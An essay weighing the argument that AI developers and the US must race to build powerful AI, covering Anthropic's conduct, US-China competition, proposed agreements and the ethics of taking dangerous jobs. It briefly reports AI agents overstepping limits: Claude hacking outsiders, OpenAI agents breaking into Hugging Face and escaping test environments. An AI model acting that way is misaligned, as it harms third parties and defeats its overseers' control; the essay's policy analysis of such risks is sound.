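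Legislation avoids this difficulty because it applies to everyone at once. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a framework, so complying took little extra work. But supporting the law was politically risky at the time, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. The law is probably the best example on his list because rivals had to comply, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to lead.

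In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving people from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access that employees have. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps across the industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This looks like the race to the top, but governments and companies also had their own reason to want outside checks, because OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Auditors may also see much less than evaluators with employee-level access.

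After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that only wanted good publicity would not have invited people to find out something this awkward. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR can only publish its findings. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, as Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

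### Calvin's list

Calvin's first four items are about speed. Anthropic has its own team designing chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and reports that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work. Amodei answers that these activities are ordinary business and began before he called for slowing down.

Calling it ordinary business is accurate but doesn't help his case much. These four items benefited Anthropic commercially and its rivals have good reason to match them, so conduct of this kind spreads most easily. Two of them also concern the first reason for alarm that Amodei gave in September, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on the same thing.

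Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally and wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful to a company that knows it will act well, but outsiders can't check how a company uses that flexibility.

Amodei accepts that Anthropic "could have handled" three things better. The first is the remark about second place. The second is a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic called these incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that claim. The third is a draft federal bill, leaked in October, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

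The draft bill is the most serious of these because Anthropic's best evidence is its support for a Californian law, and it can't easily cite that support while proposing to stop states from making such laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put its existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. By the end of November, Amodei had written that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, so criticism may have improved Anthropic's position within six weeks.

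### Six weeks in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. He said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

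Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. One day's price can move for many reasons, and rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption had been circulating that weekend, but it is hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice. If caution raises a company's share price, that is good news for the race to the top, because rivals will want to try it.

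The delay may slow dangerous AI by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and got a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic held up one stage of one model's training while the rest of its research carried on.

Lifland is more enthusiastic about another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to develop the next one. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

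| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. Anthropic can reasonably do less alone than it wants everyone to do together, since a long wait would hurt it much more if nobody else waited. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and by his estimate even the proposed law would provide a small fraction of that time. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Good evidence that other countries would join would answer only the objection that a pause is infeasible.

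### Can a company leave the dangerous part out?

Anthropic built a model that was dangerously good at hacking and then controlled who could use it. Another option is to build a capable model without the dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

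The new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. It probably removed so little because a model that learns to write and repair software well also learns most of what it needs to break into it. Filtering may work better against dangers that depend on rare facts, as some biological ones do.

This helps Anthropic's case in one respect. A company that builds a frontier model for programming will probably get one that is also good at hacking, so critics can't say that Anthropic should simply have left the hacking ability out. The other options are to restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or to build a weaker model. Moonshot gave up the first option in November when it published its model's weights, which lets anyone run the model or train it further.

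But one company's result on one test is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the world needed a better programming model that year. Anthropic would have to argue for that need on other grounds, either the model's benefits or the fact that rivals were about to have one. Moonshot's model strengthens the second argument, because Moonshot is not the leader and tried to make its model worse at hacking, yet still released one that scored 81%.

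### Objections to the whole strategy

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), a signed public statement against the company. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

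The signatories range from founders of groups that campaign for a pause to Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. Several are moral philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, who has written a great deal about when people may kill in war and self-defence.

Someone can consistently warn about a danger while building it, and the necessity argument is meant to explain how. To refute that argument, the signatories would need to show that one of its premises is false, which they don't attempt in their three-sentence statement. Their complaint about branding is stronger. Anthropic's argument, if it works, shows that Anthropic is *safer than the alternative*, but a buyer of shares or a new employee may take it to mean that the company is safe. Both sides could accept Mowshowitz's claim that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

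Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, takes the necessity argument more seriously. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

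This duty follows from a lesser-evil justification, which holds only while no milder course exists. Someone who could create a milder course but doesn't try therefore has a weaker defence each time they act. By this standard, Amodei's essays count strongly in Anthropic's favour, because he calls in them for mandatory testing, limits on recursive self-improvement and talks with China. The draft bill counts against it, and Soares would say that the way Amodei talks about the danger does too. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may sincerely think so, but governments are less likely to change the circumstances if the person asking them to sounds relaxed.

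The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, tries to infer the strategy from what Anthropic does. On this reading, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there and spend its lead on alignment research, and then finish the job and gamble on a "pivotal act", meaning a decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 considers this deeply flawed but first gives six arguments for it:

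- Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few plans that anyone has laid out in full.
- If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, the strategy might be the best one.
- People today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
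- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last three arguments are the most persuasive, and they carry some weight coming from a critic. They are also compatible with running second. The argument from negligible risk is odd, because if the risk of misalignment were negligible, the world would have much less need of a company founded out of concern about it. The argument about human morality would justify any group that thought well of itself, which should alarm anyone who remembers why OpenAI's founders refused to let Elon Musk control AGI.

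CA23 first objects that a company can use a lead for safety work only if it has one, and it expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. Amodei himself puts the gap between American companies at "a few months", which is the most Anthropic could hope for, but he wants at least a year of extra alignment work. A pause that lasted only as long as Anthropic's lead would therefore be too short, and only an agreement with the other companies could provide the time he says is needed.

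Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His denial doesn't settle the matter, because CA23 judges conduct, and the evidence on Anthropic's conduct is mixed. METR's finding that development had doubled in speed fits CA23's description, but delaying pretraining and moving more than 100 people off model-building don't look like racing as fast as possible.

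### Money and motivated reasoning

Anthropic's leaders have become very rich by doing what they say is necessary. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Of the call to slow down, Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, writes that it may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies, which need time to deal with imbalances that their own progress has caused. Karpf points out that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale of shares. (OpenAI did rule out a sale in 2026, citing safety.)

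The financial interest of Anthropic's founders does not refute the argument, because what they earn does not affect whether rivals would build regardless and with less care. Some critics have interests too, since the signatories of the November statement include people who run other AI companies. Interest matters more where outsiders have to take the company's word, such as on how dangerous an unreleased model is, than where they can check the facts, such as the date Anthropic released Mythos.

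Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the late summer of 2026, describes a bias that has little to do with money. Anthropic justifies being at the frontier partly by its distrust of the other companies, so the more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own speed. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors. Individuals are biased too, Zarkesh thinks, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. Zarkesh did not notice its extent until after leaving.

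A fairly small bias of this kind could reverse the decision. *These figures are illustrative.* In the earlier example where entry speeds up the race, a newcomer half as dangerous as its rival raises the risk of catastrophe from 16% to 17.5%. Suppose that the newcomer overestimates the rival's danger by five percentage points, so that it uses 25% instead of 20% for the rival alone and 30% instead of 25% for the rival under competition. It then calculates

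without entry: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

with entry: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

The harm no longer appears in the calculation, and any larger error would make entry look beneficial. Distrust of the rival raises both totals, but the first by more, because the newcomer expects to take the rival's place half the time.

Zarkesh's practical worry is that any agreement to slow down will suit some companies better than others, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection to one that would make it lose its position. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and let competitors judge its progress in pretraining. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but allows that OpenAI may also expect to gain from a limit based on that measure. If it was an olive branch, a rival made a sacrifice for the sake of cooperation without Anthropic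 having to be ahead of it.

Zarkesh also gives Anthropic much credit for its recent sacrifices. Distrust of competitors can be well founded, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and even CA23 thinks Anthropic's models are better behaved. But Amodei himself wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The argument for being at the frontier depends on how much the companies differ, and Anthropic's staff are badly placed to measure that.

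## The United States and China: building first to stop a rival

When the necessity argument is applied to countries, the rival is nearly always China. Proponents argue that powerful AI is coming, and that an authoritarian state that built it first could dominate everyone else, perhaps for good. They consider this worse than the risk of building it quickly at home, so they conclude that the democracies must build it first.

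American officials have made this argument openly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Eight months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. OpenAI has told the government that limits on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China, and Amodei has warned against leaving AI to authoritarian powers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, June 2026) argued that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure.

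### What the case for racing needs

By racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else does. A racing country avoids restraining its own developers and tries to slow down the other side's. They find four assumptions behind this policy:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power to dominate the world.
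3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing, or probably will.

These assumptions give a government a self-interested reason to race. To call racing morally necessary, it must also believe that its victory would be much better for the world than its rival's. Someone in Brazil might prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance and still want neither.

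Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four assumptions and argue that racing is still a mistake, because it adds to several separate dangers. AI with the wrong goals might take over. A small group might misuse AI that obeys it, or people might hand over control to AI bit by bit. Rapid disruptions might pile up until societies can't cope. Technical work on alignment deals directly with only the first of these. Racing also raises the risk of preventive war. If both governments believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the other, which is the belief that makes racing look necessary, the one that is losing has a reason to attack before the other finishes.

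They add that racing undermines safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails.

Later they question the second assumption. A small lead may not be enough for dominance, and a large one is hard to keep, because a determined state can probably steal a company's model or sabotage its data centres. AI that rapidly improves itself might create a large lead, but people are also most likely to lose control of that kind of AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

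They summarise each stage of the argument with payoffs for a country that faces one rival.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing adds to the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Countries can cooperate | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They warn that only the order of the numbers matters. In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the third, racing is better if the rival races and equal to holding back if the rival holds back. Holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back only in the last row, where cooperation brings gains of its own. The dangers of racing, as they score them, are not enough alone to make the case against it.

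As an illustration, suppose that the payoffs are exact and that *b* is the chance that the rival races. In the last row, holding back is worth 5(1 − *b*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *b*) + *b*, so holding back is better if *b* is below two thirds. A supporter of racing can fairly object that 0 is far too mild a score for permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship. If that score is −10, a country should hold back only if *b* is below about 15%. But a race could also end in human extinction, and if a race between the two countries scores −10 as well, holding back is better unless the rival is certain to race. The decision therefore depends on which disaster seems worse and how much a country's own racing adds to the danger if its rival races anyway.

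Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that no government can be certain of this, and that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. (The model of benevolent preemption also depended on what each side expected of the other.) Their argument works well against anyone who calls the race inevitable, but less well against a cautious defence ministry, which doesn't need certainty to prepare for the worst.

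### How close China is

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 took roughly eight months to come close to Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, which fits that estimate. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so outsiders can test what those models can do.

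China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

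By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which brings Horinger down to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 early in 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing single sites could mislead, since China might concentrate its chips on one project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need national parity, only enough computing power for one laboratory to match the Americans. But it compares China's supply with an American cluster of about 100,000 chips, and Colossus 2 is now nearly fifteen times that size. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent in total to about 690,000 H100s, or less than half of Colossus 2. China also has older Huawei chips and many from Nvidia, some of them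 smuggled or rented abroad, so a pooled national project could be larger than this, though it would leave every other Chinese AI company short of chips.

Wang attributes Chinese models being only months behind, with so little computing power, to better software and chip engineering and to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When American companies release better models more quickly, they also give Chinese companies better models to copy. To that extent, American speed has helped produce the close rival that is said to make speed necessary, and this counts against the builders on the test of own contribution.

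### Whether China is racing

China could be close behind without trying to reach the same goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, found no support for the view that China is racing for AGI in either its public rhetoric or the available evidence on its investment. They add that in a real race, governments would spend far more on the most advanced AI, researchers would move less freely between countries, and companies would publish fewer of their best models.

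Some later events fit this view. According to Wang, Beijing has concentrated on using AI in manufacturing. It also wants its laboratories to buy Chinese chips, although they are worse than Nvidia's. A government that thought its survival depended on reaching AGI first would hardly handicap its AI companies to help its chip industry.

But this evidence has limits. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, has said for years that AGI is its goal, and a secret state programme would leave few public traces. Beijing could also change its mind, and American officials who keep saying that the winner will dominate the world give it a reason to. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already warned that talk of a race was a danger separate from the race itself, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict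 more likely.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated rivals before. During the Second World War it feared a German atomic bomb programme that barely existed, and in the late 1950s it feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In October 1957 the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Over the next year, US intelligence analysts warned that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

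President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, partly because American spy planes had found so few. But the flights were secret and had photographed only part of the country, so he could neither publish the evidence nor be sure of it. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. The United States was in fact ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now think that only about four were in service.

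By then the fear of a missile gap had already led both Eisenhower and Kennedy to expand the American missile programmes. Kennedy did so in March 1961, several weeks after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no gap. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets planned, and that the American build-up had helped to provoke theirs. By 1970, partly because of that build-up, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

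The comparison is unfair to today's officials in one respect, because Chinese AI is real. They are guessing about what China intends and how quickly it could catch up. A defender of the missile build-up could argue that too many missiles were better than too few, since the surplus mostly sat in silos. That argument is harder to make for AI, because the speed of development is part of the danger.

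### Holding China back

If the aim is to stay ahead of China, the United States can slow China down instead of speeding up itself. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and there is good evidence that the restrictions have had an effect. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think that export controls will probably stop it from catching up by 2030. One of Huawei's problems is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia.

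Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because of smuggling and weak enforcement. Others fear that the controls have driven China to build a stronger chip industry. An article from the Asia Society replies that this exaggerates the speed and quality of China's progress. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since the controls have kept China's computing power low without keeping its models far behind.

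One way Chinese laboratories had been getting around US export controls was by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If that is right, a single regulation could delay a leading Chinese company by several months, even if no American company trained its models any faster.

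The government has been less consistent about selling chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that the administration planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", such as Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so three million of them would have roughly twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Supporters of such sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and this might work. But a government that believed the free world's survival was at stake would be unlikely to take that risk for chip sales.

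### Agreeing to stop

The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026. In September, China's commerce ministry said that their regular trade consultations had included a dialogue on AI for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

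A government that says it has no alternative to racing should at least have tried to find out whether Xi's offer was serious, even though his words commit China to very little and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the one ahead.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a strict agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The agreement would also limit research on more efficient training methods. They argue that it must cover every country because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

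Verification is the hard part, as some illustrative figures show. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned level, so small hidden clusters aren't much of a threat by themselves. The Horinger site, using all its chips at the same efficiency, would need less than nine hours. Inspectors who came once a month could miss more than eighty such runs, so they would have to monitor the chips continuously.

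Monitoring AI hardware is difficult but not hopeless, partly because very few companies make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that many steps in the supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. Epoch AI found and measured Horinger using photographs that anyone can buy, though its highest estimate was four times its lowest. Satellite images can't show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one, so Scher and colleagues would begin with on-site inspectors and later add tamper-resistant monitoring to the chips.

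Better algorithms are a more serious problem, since a government can hide ten researchers far more easily than a hundred thousand chips. If training becomes efficient enough, a government could train a forbidden model on too few chips for inspectors to reliably find. Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They also say that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. But a government can't use its own unwillingness as proof that nothing else was possible.

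In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. Under their plan, "mutually assured AI malfunction", each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The countries wouldn't have to trust each other, but each would need to know what the other was building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan might buy time, but they leave open whether it is wise. If cyberattacks stopped working, the countries would have to threaten to bomb data centres, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could start the war that the policy was supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to some extent during the Cold War.

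### What to do with a lead

Export controls can't hold China back for ever, but safety researchers say they lack time, and Amodei himself wants only an extra year or two for alignment. Anything that delays China also lets America move more slowly and still stay ahead. The delay makes AI safer only if American developers use it to slow down. Otherwise it gives them a longer lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, as these estimates imply, the American company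 could keep pace using about 29% of its computing power. With 57%, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would grow.

The plan fails if China steals the models, or if the government sells China enough chips to close the gap. Theft is a danger at any speed, and Parrack sees it as a reason to slow down because companies need time to improve their security. Haste has also caused delays. In 2026, OpenAI had to pause training and cancel a release after its agents broke out of their test environments.

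Some American officials and companies argue that the country can't regulate AI at home because China won't. An article in Lawfare calls this a fallacy, and if Parrack's figures are even roughly right, it is one, at least for rules that apply to every American developer. A company that slows down alone could still be overtaken within weeks or months, but by other American companies. The Chinese threat might justify keeping some American developer ahead of China, but not Anthropic's hurry to stay ahead of OpenAI, or OpenAI's to catch up with Anthropic.

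## Taking the job: would someone else have done it?

A person offered dangerous work can reason much as companies and countries do. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist, George, to test that reasoning. George has just finished his doctorate. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons, but George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will advance the research faster.

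Anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes should tell George to accept, since his family will be better off and the weapons will probably arrive later. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also disliked how easy outcome-based reasoning made the question look. On that view, George is as responsible for what he fails to stop the other chemist from doing as for what he does himself, which Williams called "negative responsibility". George's life would then depend on other people's plans, and a keen enough rival could oblige him to spend years on work he thinks is evil. His opposition to the weapons would count only as one more preference in the total. Williams called requiring George to take the job on these grounds an attack on his integrity, meaning that it cuts his actions off from his convictions.

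Williams didn't think convictions always outweigh consequences. In a companion example, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case they will spare the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot.

Critics reply that George is putting his own conscience ahead of the lives of the people the weapons may kill. The complaint is fair if the colleague is right, but George has only the colleague's prediction to go on, and the colleague is trying to recruit him.

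### A hundred bandits

Jonathan Glover, another English philosopher, had more sympathy for judging acts by their results. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he examined two excuses that people often treat as one: that my contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else will do it if I don't.

Glover answered the excuse about size with a story. A hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, and each has a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The bandits later develop scruples, so on their next raid each of them takes a single bean from every villager. Nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed no one, and yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that an imperceptible share of a harm is still a share. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable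 harm, each bandit has caused a hundredth of it. (He treated cases with a sharp threshold differently. Most votes don't change an election, but one might, so a voter should consider the chance of casting the decisive one.)

The same division for AI gives each employee a share that isn't negligible, even at a company with thousands of staff. To use illustrative figures, suppose a company with 5,000 staff adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people on Earth. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee. If the company instead lowers the risk by one point, each employee's share is 16,000 expected lives saved.

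The bean example doesn't rebut the excuse that someone else would have done it, however. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers will lose their lunch whatever any one bandit decides.

### The replaceability argument

That excuse is the replaceability argument. Set out in full, it runs:

1. If I turn the job down, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in it as I would.
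3. So my taking the job makes nothing worse.
4. It isn't wrong to do something that makes nothing worse.
5. So I may take the job.

Williams's objection is to premise 4. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the labour market, and they are false more often than people who rely on them tend to assume. The replacement may be less able, or may arrive months later, or the employer may never find one. Let *h* be the harm George would do in the job, *k* the harm his rival would do over the same period, and *c* the share of that period the employer can expect to have the rival at work. Then

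extra harm from taking the job = *h* − *c* · *k*

These figures are also illustrative. If George would do 7 units of harm and the rival 10, and the rival would certainly take the job and start at once, George prevents 3 units by accepting. Suppose instead there is only an 80% chance that the rival would take the job, and the post would stand empty for the first fifth of the period. Then *c* is 0.64, the expected harm if George refuses is 6.4 units, and he adds 0.6 units by accepting. If George's acceptance also sends the rival to another weapons laboratory, where he adds 4 units of harm, George makes things worse by 1 unit even when *c* is 1.

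Economists would add that replacement is usually a matter of degree. When one qualified person leaves a labour market, pay rises slightly, which attracts some other workers and leads employers to hire a little less. If workers and employers are equally sensitive to pay, total employment falls by about half a job. It falls by nearly a whole job when few other people can do the work. AI companies act as though their best researchers are hard to replace. For example, when DeepMind tried to hire OpenAI's first recruits, Altman proposed raising their pay.

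Glover also stressed that one person's conduct affects what others do. A refusal can encourage a colleague to refuse, but only if the colleague hears about it. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project under orders not to tell anyone why, so his departure could hardly have encouraged others to refuse.

Premise 1 can also be true only because everyone believes it. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for George's job, and each dislikes the work but would take it because he expects that one of the others otherwise would. The laboratory fills the post easily, although all ten would have refused if each had expected the others to refuse. In Williams's story, Premise 1 doesn't depend on this belief, because the rival wants the job for its own sake.

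The argument that someone else would have done the job sometimes holds, but only if a replacement is ready, would do just as much harm and wants the work for independent reasons, and if the refusal would not lead anyone else to act. A receptionist at a weapons laboratory probably meets these conditions, but a leading weapons designer almost never does.

Replaceability also poses a problem for people who take a job to do good, because someone else might have done the same good. A safety researcher who says the company would build its models anyway must explain why it wouldn't also have hired another safety researcher. The defence works best for someone who is easy to replace in the harmful parts of the job but hard to replace in the useful parts.

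### Complicity

Even if every premise about the labour market is true and George makes no difference, he may still bear some responsibility. A getaway driver can't escape conviction by proving that the gang had a second driver ready.

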